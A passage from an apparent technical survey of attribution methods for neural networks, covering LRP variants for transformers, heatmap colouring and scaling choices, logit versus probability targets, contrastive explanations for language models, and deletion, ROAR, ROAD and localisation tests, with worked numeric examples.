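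Chefer and colleagues tested the method on vision transformers and one text classification problem and reported that it clearly outperformed earlier methods. Achtibat and colleagues object that its scores approximate an average of squared relevance, so they are no longer shares of the prediction. Later the same year, a follow-up by Chefer's group dropped the LRP part, multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, and kept only the positive products. In the small head, the derivative of the output with respect to an attention weight is the corresponding value, so the products are 1.5 and 2.5, the same as the contributions. But if v₂ were −10, its contribution of −2.5 would appear as zero, so the map cannot show evidence against a prediction.

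### Holding the attention pattern fixed

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified attention heads and LayerNorm as the main reasons gradients give unreliable explanations in transformers. They treat the attention weights and the normalisation statistics as constants during the backward pass. An attention head is then a sum of the values with fixed weights, and LayerNorm is a linear step, so the usual LRP rules apply to both. In the small head, the values receive 1.5 and 2.5, and the query and keys receive nothing. In software, one can implement this by turning off differentiation through the attention weights and LayerNorm's denominators.

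Ali and colleagues worked mainly on language models. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not at the activation functions of the MLPs. Results reported for the method can therefore depend on the implementation.

### AttnLRP

AttnLRP handles normalisation as Ali and colleagues do, but it also sends relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys. It uses the ε rule for linear steps. At an activation function with one input and one output, it passes all the relevance on unchanged. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and gradient × input would not preserve the total relevance there. For example, GELU turns an input of 1 into 0.84, but gradient × input would assign 1.08 to that input.

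For products, AttnLRP uses the equal split. For softmax, it linearises the function at the actual input and lets a constant term absorb whatever the matches don't account for. If Rⱼ is the relevance of attention weight Aⱼ, the match sᵢ receives

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (Rᵢ − Aᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

A match of zero now receives no relevance, which removes the cause of the exploding values. In the small head, the two products of attention weight and value have relevance 1.5 and 2.5. Each product's relevance is split equally between its attention weight and its value, so both the weights and the values get 0.75 and 1.25. The first match then receives 1.1·(0.75 − 0.75·2) = −0.82, and the second receives 0. The negative sign is correct because a stronger first match would move attention from the value 10 to the value 2. Half of the −0.82 goes to the query and half to the first key.

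| Input | Gradient × input | Attention fixed | AttnLRP | Effect of setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query q | −1.65 | 0 | −0.41 | −2 |
| Key k₁ | −1.65 | 0 | −0.41 | −2 |
| Key k₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value v₁ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Value v₂ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 0.70 | 4 | 1.18 | – |

The AttnLRP scores add up to 1.18, less than a third of the output, because the constant term receives the other 2.82. Achtibat and colleagues count this share as conserved because it belongs to a bias, but it isn't assigned to any token.

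The rules also depend on details that don't affect the output. Adding 1 to both matches leaves the attention weights unchanged, but it changes the relevance of the matches from −0.82 and 0 to −1.57 and 0.75. The equal split depends on how the program groups its multiplications. The three factors get 6, 6 and 12 if it computes 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). AttnLRP therefore lacks implementation invariance. This matters in practice for linear attention, a variant without softmax that uses less compute, because a program can group the multiplication of queries, keys and values in either way.

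Achtibat and colleagues derive all the rules from Taylor expansions, but they expand softmax around the actual input and normalisation around zero. Sixt and Landgraf criticised deep Taylor decomposition for allowing the same freedom to choose reference points, so the case for AttnLRP has to rest on experiments.

The original experiments used models from the early 2020s. For an image transformer and LLaMA 2, the researchers replaced parts of the input in order from most to least relevant, then in reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means the ranking better separates important parts from unimportant ones. For Mixtral and Flan-T5, they measured how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer to a question about a text.

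| Model and task | Attention fixed | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, photographs | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMA 2-7b, next word on Wikipedia | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, questions | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions | 0.91 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP did better in every row, but for different reasons. For ViT-B-16, both figures include the γ rule in the linear layers. With the ε rule, the version with fixed attention scored only 2.53, so nearly all of the improvement on images came from the γ rule and very little from sending relevance through softmax. Achtibat and colleagues therefore advise users of vision transformers to bypass softmax when speed matters. They attribute much of the gain on Mixtral to its additional softmax layers, which select the expert MLPs that process each token. The LLaMA 2 results are better evidence for sending relevance through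 attention itself. AttnLRP's developers ran all of these tests.

Rollout covers only attention, but AttnLRP also gives scores to neurons inside the MLPs. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the small language model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic". One highly relevant neuron, in layer 17, responded to texts about cold. When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in a candy store. They changed both neurons at once, so the result doesn't show how much the cold neuron contributed to "Arctic".

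### The relevance of position

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer needs a positional encoding. Some models learn a vector for each position and add it to the token's embedding. Others, including the LLaMA models, use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The match between a query and a key then depends on how far apart their tokens are.

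In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods lose the relevance of positional encodings. They treat each input as a token paired with its position. When the model adds a position's number to a token's number, the ε rule divides the relevance of the sum between them in proportion to their values. If the token's number is 3, the position's number is 1 and the sum has a relevance of 4, the position gets about 1, which a map of the tokens alone would omit. For rotary encoding, their method gives the rotation half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key, separately in each layer. This requires a method such as AttnLRP, because methods that treat the attention weights as fixed pass no relevance to the queries and keys.

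A token's final score is the sum of the positive parts of its own relevance and of its position's relevance in all layers. Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules conserve relevance, but the displayed scores may not add up to the prediction because the negative parts are discarded afterwards.

The tests covered LLaMA 2, a smaller LLaMA variant, LLaMA 3-8B and three sizes of the image transformer DeiT. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3, adding position raised the main score from 0.365 for AttnLRP to 0.377. For predicting the next token, the score rose only from 0.559 to 0.562. Using the relevance of position alone gave 0.374 on the multiple-choice questions, which is surprisingly high for scores that leave out the tokens' own embeddings. On images, the new method was better than AttnLRP at identifying patches the network could do without, but in half of the comparisons it was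 worse at identifying the patches that mattered most, by up to 1.2 points.

### DAVE

The attributions of image transformers often show a grid that follows the borders of the patches. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace part of the noise to the gradient. They write each layer as a linear operator that depends on the input, applied to that same input, plus a bias:

F(x) = L(x)·x + b

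The derivative of F then has two parts. One is L(x), the transformation the layer applied to this input. The other describes how that transformation would change if the input changed. DAVE discards the second part, which Wróbel and colleagues consider unstable and irrelevant to this prediction.

In the normalisation example, L(x) is division by 5, which gives scores of 0.6 and 0. The discarded part contributes −0.216 and −0.384, and adding these to the scores gives the gradient × input values of 0.384 and −0.384. In attention, L(x) contains the attention weights, so DAVE holds the attention pattern fixed, as Ali and colleagues do.

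The method then averages over many copies of the image. It shifts or rotates each copy slightly, adds random noise, computes L for the whole network and moves the result back to the original position. The image's content moves with the copies but the patch grid does not, so averaging weakens the grid pattern in the result. Finally, DAVE multiplies the average by the input. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns they remove contribute to the model's behaviour, but they remove them because these patterns stay much the same from one image to the next and so explain little about any particular prediction.

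DAVE's developers applied it to DeiT, the self-supervised transformer DINO, and B-cos networks, which are designed to be easier to interpret. They report that its maps are more stable and precise than those of existing methods. In one example, they rotated a picture by 5 degrees and shifted it by 20 pixels, and DAVE highlighted the same features as before while AttnLRP did not. Some of this stability is built in, because DAVE averages over such changes.

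### Hierarchical vision transformers

The original vision transformer keeps the same grid of patches throughout and lets every patch attend to every other. Among newer designs, Swin restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages, PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values, and EfficientViT uses linear attention. Some steps in these networks have no published relevance rule, so a developer using AttnLRP may fall back on the ordinary gradient for those steps.

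Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, avoid deriving rules for each new design by reducing the designs to four types of operation:

- **Linear maps**, such as the projections to queries, keys and values. HiLRP uses the γ rule here, with γ = 0.25. For the two-neuron network worked through so far, this setting gives scores of −1.30 and 5.30.
- **Products** of two quantities that both depend on the input. HiLRP holds one factor fixed and sends all the relevance through the other. In attention, the fixed factor is the attention weight.
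- **Normalisation and gating**, including softmax and LayerNorm. HiLRP holds the denominator or gate fixed.
- **Reindexing**, which moves numbers around without combining them, such as dividing an image into windows. The relevance moves back with the numbers.

These rules cover any network built from the four types of operation. Merging four patches, for example, needs no rule of its own because it consists of placing their numbers in one list and applying a linear map. A network with another kind of operation needs an additional rule. State-space models need one because they pass information from token to token by a recurrence instead of attention.

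To see what happens without these rules, Nishankar and colleagues extended AttnLRP to five networks with ordinary gradients at the unsupported steps. They compared the sum of the pixel scores with the logit, using a measure where 1 means perfect conservation. They also recorded how often the pixel with the highest score lay on the object. Each figure comes from 100 images.

| Network | Extended AttnLRP: sum | Extended AttnLRP: on object | HiLRP: sum | HiLRP: on object |
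|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

With the extended AttnLRP, the total relevance fell to zero in four networks and more than tripled in the fifth, yet the maps still looked reasonable. This is possible because a heatmap or a localisation test depends only on the maximum score. In the normalisation example, the scores of 0.384 and −0.384 add up to zero but still have a clear maximum.

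A single normalisation layer without its rule causes the collapse, and the software gives no error message. In timm, a widely used library of image models, some specialised normalisation layers bypass a rule the user attached to the general type. HiLRP therefore checks every normalisation layer and stops if any lacks the rule. The same problem affects CLIP, a model that compares images with captions, because its similarity measure is also scale-invariant. HiLRP holds the denominator of that measure fixed as well.

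HiLRP's own sums are far from 1. Nishankar and colleagues claim exact conservation only for the tokens, which they checked in a high-precision reference implementation. They attribute the loss at the pixels to the γ rule in the first layers. A sum of 0.13 still means that 87% of the logit is missing from the pixel scores. On EfficientViT-B2, the total also depends on the value of γ, which the theory does not determine. MobileViT-v2, whose normalisation covers the entire image, falls outside the four types, and HiLRP did worse there than most of its competitors. All of these figures come from HiLRP's developers.

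### Should relevance flow through the attention pattern?

The main disagreement is whether to send relevance to the queries and keys, as AttnLRP does, or to hold the attention weights fixed. In the small head, setting the query to zero would make the attention weights equal and raise the output from 4 to 6, so the query matters, but its score is zero when attention is fixed. A word in a question also scores zero under fixed attention if it affects the answer only by directing attention to the right sentence. AttnLRP gives the query −0.41, which has the correct sign but is much smaller in magnitude than the removal effect of −2. With fixed attention, the scores of the values equal their removal effects exactly, while AttnLRP halves those scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about this mismatch between relevance and removal.

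With the attention pattern fixed, the scores are easier to interpret as shares of the prediction. In an ablation by Nishankar and colleagues, AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for fixed attention. On the standard transformer ViT-B, however, the softmax rule located objects better. *Playing the Network Backward* found the opposite when it replaced fixed attention with the full gradient through the attention block. The share of relevance on the object fell from 0.711 to 0.624. The full gradient doubles relevance at products, while AttnLRP splits it equally, which weakens this result as evidence against AttnLRP.

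For language models, the LLaMA 2 results support propagating relevance through the attention pattern. For images, the difference was small once both methods used the γ rule, and DAVE and HiLRP treat attention as fixed. A map made with fixed attention shows which tokens supplied the content of the prediction, given where the heads attended, but not which tokens made the heads attend there.

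## How do scores become a highlighted image or text?

For a colour picture, a backward pass produces three scores per pixel, many of them negative, while a heatmap shows only one colour per pixel. Bach and colleagues left visualisation outside the scope of the paper that introduced LRP, but some display choices can make evidence against a label look like evidence for it.

### One number per pixel

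Suppose the red, green and blue values of one pixel have relevance scores of 3, −4 and 0. There are several ways to combine them:

| Rule | Score of the pixel |
|---|---|
| Sum | −1 |
| Mean | −0.33 |
| Maximum | 3 |
| Largest absolute value | 4 |
| Root of the mean square | 2.89 |

In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) consider the last four rules for networks that detect fungal infection and missing husk on barley grains. They warn that the last two discard the sign. The maximum can also mislead, since it shows this pixel as supporting the prediction although its three scores together count against it. For contributions, the sum is safest because it preserves the total of the original numbers. The mean is a third of the sum, so it looks identical once the map is scaled.

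Many displays deliberately drop the sign of each score and show only its absolute value. Suppose the logit for "great white shark" is 2, with contributions of 4 from the fin, 3 from the body and −5 from a seal next to the shark. The absolute values are 4, 3 and 5, so the seal is the brightest region on the map. It looks like the main reason for the label, although it is the only region that lowered the logit.

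Taking absolute values loses less information with a plain gradient, because the gradient's sign does not mark evidence for or against the class. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based methods consistently depended on absolute values in its tests, and then used them for these methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows maps with absolute values and also with different colours for positive and negative scores.

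### Clipping and scaling

A few pixels usually have far higher gradients than the rest. If one pixel scores 100 and no other scores more than 5, a linear scale leaves the others at 5% brightness or less. Smilkov and colleagues found that such maps can be almost entirely black, so they cap the values at the 99th percentile. In a map of 224 × 224 pixels, this gives the top 500 or so pixels the same colour.

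*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) takes the absolute values of the scores, adds them across the three colour channels, caps the sums at the 99th percentile and scales them to the range from 0 to 1. The first two steps give 7 for the pixel with scores of 3, −4 and 0, but reversing them would give 1.

Some displays also cut off low scores. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) sets every score below the 80th percentile to the lowest value. Four fifths of the picture then has the background colour regardless of how the relevance was distributed, so even a diffuse map looks concentrated.

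Scaling each map by its own maximum removes the difference between strong and weak evidence. Take a network with a single logit that separates sharks from everything else, so that a logit of 0 means a probability of 50%. It sees two photographs, and the contributions of four regions add up to the logit:

| Region | Photo A | Photo B | A, own scale | B, own scale | B, shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
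| Fin | 3 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Body | 1.5 | 0.015 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Seal | −0.5 | −0.005 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.002 |
| Sea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | 4 | 0.04 | | | |

The network gives photo A a 98% probability of showing a shark and photo B 51%. Scaling each photo's map separately makes the two maps identical. Tětková and colleagues therefore divide all maps from one method by the same number, the 99th percentile over the whole set. On this scale photo B's map is almost blank, which is accurate but hides the pattern of its scores. Printing the logit next to a separately scaled map would show both the pattern and the strength of the prediction.

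In a video, scaling each frame's relevance scores separately would make an irrelevant frame look as important as a decisive one. *Expresso-AI* (2026), which explains networks that diagnose depression from video, scales the scores over the whole clip and lets 2% of the values fall outside the range. It reports much smoother maps than are usual for single images.

A shared scale doesn't help when the maps come from different methods, because their scores can differ greatly in size. To average such maps, Tětková and colleagues first convert the scores in each one to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This preserves the ranking of the pixels but not the meaning of zero. About half the pixels end up below zero, even if all of them originally supported the prediction.

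### Colour, overlay and outline

Signed scores need a diverging palette, which runs from one colour through a neutral midpoint to another. The midpoint has to be at zero. If the scores range from −2 to 8 and the software puts white halfway, at 3, a pixel with a score of 2 appears in the colour for opposing evidence. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather-forecasting networks, detects signed scores automatically and centres their palette at zero. For scores that are never negative, it uses a palette that runs in one direction, from low to high.

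There is no standard colour for support. Tětková and colleagues use green for positive scores and red for negative ones, while the patent application by Bach and colleagues uses red for evidence in favour of a class and blue for evidence against it. A reader who moves from one to the other without checking the legend will mistake evidence for a class as evidence against it, or the reverse. People with the most common forms of colour blindness also have trouble telling red from green. *See What I Mean?* (2025) describes an experiment on how palettes affect the way people with and without visual impairments read heatmaps. One of the palettes, Cividis, suits colour-blind readers, but it runs from dark blue to yellow without a neutral midpoint, so it does not mark zero.

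When the scores belong to patches or to the cells of a coarse grid, the software enlarges the score map to the size of the picture, as Grad-CAM does, and can then lay it over the photograph. The patent application describes one way to do this, which takes each pixel's brightness from a greyscale copy of the photograph and its hue from the relevance score. Brightness needs a lower limit, because a nearly black area, such as a killer whale's back, would otherwise have no visible hue and look irrelevant whatever its score. *GeoXplain* can draw the scores as contour lines instead, so that they don't clash with the colours of the weather map underneath.

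Thresholding turns a map into a region by keeping only the pixels above some value. A percentile threshold on a single map selects pixels even if the scores are pure noise. For example, the top 5% of a 224 × 224 map is always about 2,500 pixels. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) computes percentiles across the maps of a whole set of images, so one image may show a large region and another none. It uses two thresholds, hiding everything below the lower one, showing everything above the upper one and fading in the values between them. The patent application also proposes extracting regions with large absolute scores. Such a region may consist entirely of evidence against the class, so the outline also needs to show whether the scores are positive or negative.

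### Shading words

In text, each number in a token's embedding has a score, as each of a pixel's three colours does in an image. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds these scores to get one score for the token, and the patent application does the same for words. If the scores were 0.9, −0.7 and 0.1, the token would get 0.3.

*AllenNLP Interpret* (2019), a toolkit for explaining language networks, instead uses the length of each token's gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components. A length cannot be negative, so the shading shows how sensitive the output is to each token but not whether the token supported the prediction.

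Many networks split rarer words into pieces, but a reader wants a score for the whole word. Suppose "un", "believ" and "able" have scores of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.6. Their sum is 0.9 and their mean is 0.3. The sum suits scores that represent contributions, because the word scores then add up to the same total as the token scores, but it can make a word stand out merely because it has many pieces. The mean avoids this, but the word scores no longer add up to that total.

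Special tokens also cause a scaling problem. The marker at the start of a text often receives a disproportionate share of the relevance, because attention heads tend to direct spare attention to it. If the marker scores 20 and the strongest word scores 2, scaling by the maximum gives that word a tenth of full colour. Tan and colleagues show special tokens in grey and scale by the largest absolute score among the other tokens. This makes the words readable, but the coloured words may account for only a small part of the total relevance.

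### Logit or probability

The choice of target score comes before the backward pass, and no display setting can undo it afterwards. For a classifier, the obvious candidates are the logit z of a class c and its probability p. Differentiating the softmax function gives

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σₖ pₖ · ∂zₖ/∂x)

The term in brackets is the gradient of the class's own logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. Explaining the probability therefore compares the class with its competitors, whereas explaining the logit does not. The disadvantage of explaining the probability is that its gradient shrinks as the network becomes certain. With two classes and a probability of 99.9%, it is about a thousandth of the difference between the two logits' gradients.

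The logit has a different weakness. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the image. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by altering a network so that all its logits depend strongly on one corner of its last pooling layer. The network's probabilities and the Grad-CAM maps for them stay the same, but the maps for the logit, which should show the position of a soccer ball, are strongly distorted.

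*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) favours the probability. One of its arguments is that anyone who regards the logits as the real output should also train the network with an error measure defined on logits. The paper also tried the logarithm of the probability and, with few exceptions, saw no noticeable difference. For plain gradients and Grad-CAM this has to be so, since

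∂(ln p_c)/∂x = (1/p_c) · ∂p_c/∂x

The two maps differ only by a constant factor, which disappears when each map is scaled by its own maximum.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* found, in contrast, that gradient-based and integration-based methods located the relevant region better when they explained the logit. The two findings are compatible because the altered network shows what can go wrong with logits, while the benchmark measures how they behave in the networks it tested.

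### Which class, and how much of the answer

*AllenNLP Interpret* explains the network's own prediction rather than the correct answer, because the aim is to find out why the network made that prediction. For a network that reads handwritten digits, Bach and colleagues report that the main evidence for "3" was the middle stroke of the 3 and the empty space on its left, where an 8 would have lines. Explaining a different class answers a different question. When they asked why a 4 was not a 9, the evidence against "9" was the gap at the top of the 4. Their application also allows several outputs to serve as one target, so that "car" and "truck" together give a map for "automobile".

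A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token has its own logits and therefore its own map. To explain a whole answer with one map, one can use the logarithm of the answer's probability, which is a sum over its tokens:

ln P(answer) = Σₜ ln p(tokenₜ | prompt and earlier tokens)

The sum can hide strong effects. A word in the prompt that contributes 2 to the first token and −2 to the second has a total of zero and stays white. Earlier tokens of the answer also serve as input for later ones, so they receive part of the relevance.

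### The contrastive target

The contrastive target is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another:

Δ = z_a − z_b = ln(p_a / p_b)

The second equality holds because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. A difference of 1 means the model assigns the first answer e¹ ≈ 2.7 times the probability of the second. Anything added equally to all the logits also cancels, so the trick with the altered network doesn't work here. Unlike the probability, the difference does not level off when the model is nearly certain.

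*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied this target to language models. A model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and the choice involves part of speech, number, tense and meaning. For the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". An ordinary map mostly highlights "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing" but would fit "crying" or "walking" just as well. When the researchers asked why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", the map highlighted "dog". When the alternative was "walking", it highlighted "stop".

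A made-up example shows how the subtraction works. A model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and the alternative is "is". Suppose a method whose scores add up to the logit gives these results:

| Token | Score for "are" | Score for "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| keys | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| to | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| the | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| cabinet | 4.0 | 5.5 | −1.5 |
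| Sum | 8.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

In the map for "are" alone, "cabinet" has the deepest colour because some verb is likely to follow it. The contrastive map shows that "keys" favoured the plural and "cabinet" the singular. The difference of 1.5 makes "are" about 4.5 times as probable as "is". If the display used absolute values, "cabinet" would again look like a reason for choosing "are".

Subtracting one output's map from another's gives the same result as explaining the difference between the two outputs directly if the method is gradient × input or integrated gradients with a fixed baseline. This is not true of gradient lengths, and Yin and Neubig subtract the gradients before taking the length. With LRP, the result can depend on whether the program subtracts the output weights before the backward pass or the maps after it, because rules such as z⁺ treat positive and negative contributions differently.

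Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". For each of 12 types of grammatical contrast, they wrote a rule that marks the decisive word, here "teenagers". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores matched these marks better overall than ordinary scores did. Ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. In most cases, the advantage of contrastive scores grew with the distance between the decisive word and the prediction. The test assumes that the models rely on the marked word, but a model could get the right answer from some other cue.

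How informative a contrastive map is depends on how well the alternative is chosen. Tan and colleagues use such maps to study language-model failures. They take the first token at which an answer goes wrong and require an alternative that leads the model back to a correct answer. They leave contrasts between whole phrases or reasoning steps to future work.

### Beyond pictures and words

Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and the Technical University of Berlin had other uses in mind besides display when they filed their patent application in March 2015. The application's "items" may also be sentences, paragraphs, the connections in a graph or entries in a table of financial data about companies. The European Patent Office's *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Network* (2021) records a European patent published in July 2021 and related filings in Brazil, Canada, China,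 Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States.

The claims cover highlighting and also systems in which no person looks at the scores. One system compresses data and preserves more detail where the relevance is high. In surveillance video, for example, it would use more bits for scenes in which a network has detected a suspect. It would set a region's compression rate using one number that summarises the region's pixel scores, such as a generalised mean or a quantile. Another system uses the scores to select where to gather more data. It scores a low-resolution microscope image and then measures only the relevant part again at high resolution. A further claim covers adding up the relevance of the neurons inside the network over many inputs to find connections that the network could do without.

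Bach and colleagues describe these systems as possibilities. The experiments in the application use handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, and none tests compression. A compression program that scored a face too low would discard detail that nobody could recover, whereas a viewer can still check a misleading heatmap against the intact photograph.

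## How can one test whether the highlighted portions mattered to the network?

For an ordinary network, nobody knows the correct relevance scores. If the map of a shark photograph highlights a boat, the method may be wrong or the network may have used the boat, and the map looks the same in both cases. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, call this lack of a ground truth a central challenge and describe the usual tests as indirect proxies. Researchers can change the input and watch the output, compare the map with a region that people have marked, or build artificial data in which only certain parts can matter.

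### Deletion and insertion

Deletion extends the removal experiment from one portion to all of them. One ranks the portions by relevance, replaces the highest with a neutral value such as black, and runs the network again. Then one replaces the second-highest as well, and continues until the whole input is blank. If the top-ranked portions mattered, the target score falls early, so a low average over the steps is good. Insertion starts from the blank input and restores the portions in the same order, so a high average is good. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced both measures in *RISE* (2018). For N portions, with k running from 1 to N, they are

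deletion = (1/N) · Σₖ f(x without its top k portions)

insertion = (1/N) · Σₖ f(blank input plus the top k portions of x)

Each average is the area under a curve that plots the target score against the share of the input removed or restored.

Suppose a linear model scores a photograph for "shark", and the fin contributes 4, the body 3, a boat 1, the sea 0 and a seal −2, for a total of 6. The table compares two orders for removing these five regions, one by signed contribution and the other by absolute value, as on a map that shows only the strength of each score.

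| Step | Signed order: removed | Target score | Absolute order: removed | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fin | 2 | Fin | 2 |
| 2 | Body | −1 | Body | −1 |
| 3 | Boat | −2 | Seal | 1 |
| 4 | Sea | −2 | Boat | 0 |
| 5 | Seal | 0 | Sea | 0 |
| Average | | −0.6 | | 0.4 |

The signed order does better because its average is lower. The absolute order removes the seal at the third step, which raises the target score because the seal was evidence against "shark". The signed order also does better on insertion, where higher is better, with 6.6 against 5.6 for the absolute order.

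Both measures use only the order of the scores, so a good result cannot confirm a score's sign or size. A map that scores five pixels 4, 3, 1, 0 and −2 gets the same result as one that scores them 100, 5, 4, 3 and 2. In the two-neuron network at (1, 2), setting x₂ to zero first takes f from 4 to −4, and then setting x₁ to zero takes it to 0, an average of −2. The opposite order gives 4 and then 0, an average of 2. Deletion rewards a lower average, so it favours any method that ranks x₂ first. Gradient × input does so with (−4, 8), the γ rule with (0.4, 3.6) and the z⁺ rule with (1.33, 2.67). All three get the same result, although x₁ counts against the prediction in the first and for it in the other two.

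Many researchers, including AttnLRP's developers, also remove the least relevant portions first, which should leave the target score high. If the filler is the same, this test produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order. Su and Luo set the 196 patches of each ImageNet photograph to zero one by one in both orders and subtracted the area under one score curve from the area under the other. Attention rollout scored 0.27, an LRP-based method 0.34 and their own method 0.38.

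Samek, Binder and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned* (2015). They replaced 100 squares of 9 × 9 pixels, about 16% of each photograph, with random values, starting with the most relevant squares. The class score fell faster with LRP's ranking than with the rankings from sensitivity analysis and deconvolution. The group included LRP's inventors. The comparison predates Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and image transformers, so it shows only that LRP did better than the methods available then.

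### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with black squares over the fin resembles nothing the network saw in training. The network's score may fall because the fin is gone, or because the squares' hard edges disrupt its computation. This second effect can differ in size between methods, since one map may highlight a compact patch and another thousands of scattered pixels. A method could therefore score best on this test by choosing the pixels whose removal distorts the image most.

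Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tested this with ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They computed a relevance map for every training and test image and replaced a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. They trained a new network on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on images with such gaps, a fall in accuracy means that the missing pixels carried information about the class. By this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that compute gradients for many noisy copies of the image did much better. One averages the squared gradients, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the gradients.

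But ROAR tests a retrained network, not the one that produced the maps. Suppose the original network recognises sharks only by the fin, although the body would do just as well. A correct map highlights the fin. Once the fin is removed, the new network learns to use the body and stays accurate, so the correct map scores poorly. The new network can also stay accurate by learning the class from the shape of the removed region, such as the grey silhouette left when a map covers exactly the shark.

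Rong, Leemann and colleagues examined this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), keeps the original network and improves the filler. Each missing pixel gets a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Some neighbours may be missing too, so the program solves for all of them at once. In a single row with a known 10 on the left, a known 40 on the right and two gaps a and b between them, the equations are

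a = (10 + b)/2 and b = (a + 40)/2

which give a = 20 and b = 30. The gap blends into its surroundings, so its outline is harder to see, and nobody has to train a new network. Rong and colleagues found that removing the most relevant and the least relevant pixels first led to much more consistent rankings of the methods than with a fixed colour.

ROAD still depends on a choice of filler for the removed pixels. A smooth patch in place of the shark's fin looks less unnatural than a black one, but the image still differs from a photograph of a shark without a fin. The choice of filler can determine which attribution method scores best, as *Back to the Baseline* proved for linear models.

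### Does the map land on the object?

Localisation tests leave the image unchanged and compare the relevance map with a region that people have marked, usually around the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies within that region. Other measures calculate the share of relevance inside the object's outline, or threshold the map and compare the resulting region with the outline.

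*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers: the convolutional network ResNet-50, the standard transformer ViT-B/16 and six newer designs, including Swin and EfficientViT. Each classified the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which have exact object outlines. For the pointing game, the benchmark used the smallest rectangle around each object. These rectangles cover 59% of the picture on average, so a randomly chosen pixel scores a hit more than half the time.

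Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game on three of the networks. On those three, between 51% and 60% of its relevance lay inside the outline, compared with 18% for a random map. None of the six methods measured this way exceeded 60% on any network. VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's share was 27%, and its pointing score of 0.55 was worse than chance. Slow methods had no clear advantage. Occlusion, which covers one part of the image after another, took 11 seconds per image and did slightly worse in the pointing game on average than SmoothGrad, which took 0.02 seconds.

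A map that ignores the image can still score well on localisation tests. As a control, Nishankar and colleagues scored a fixed blob, brightest in the centre, in the HiLRP paper. ImageNet objects tend to be large and central, and the blob reached the top of the pointing game's range. It also beat every real method on two measures that compare the whole map with the object's region. A localisation score therefore means little unless the same table includes the blob's score.

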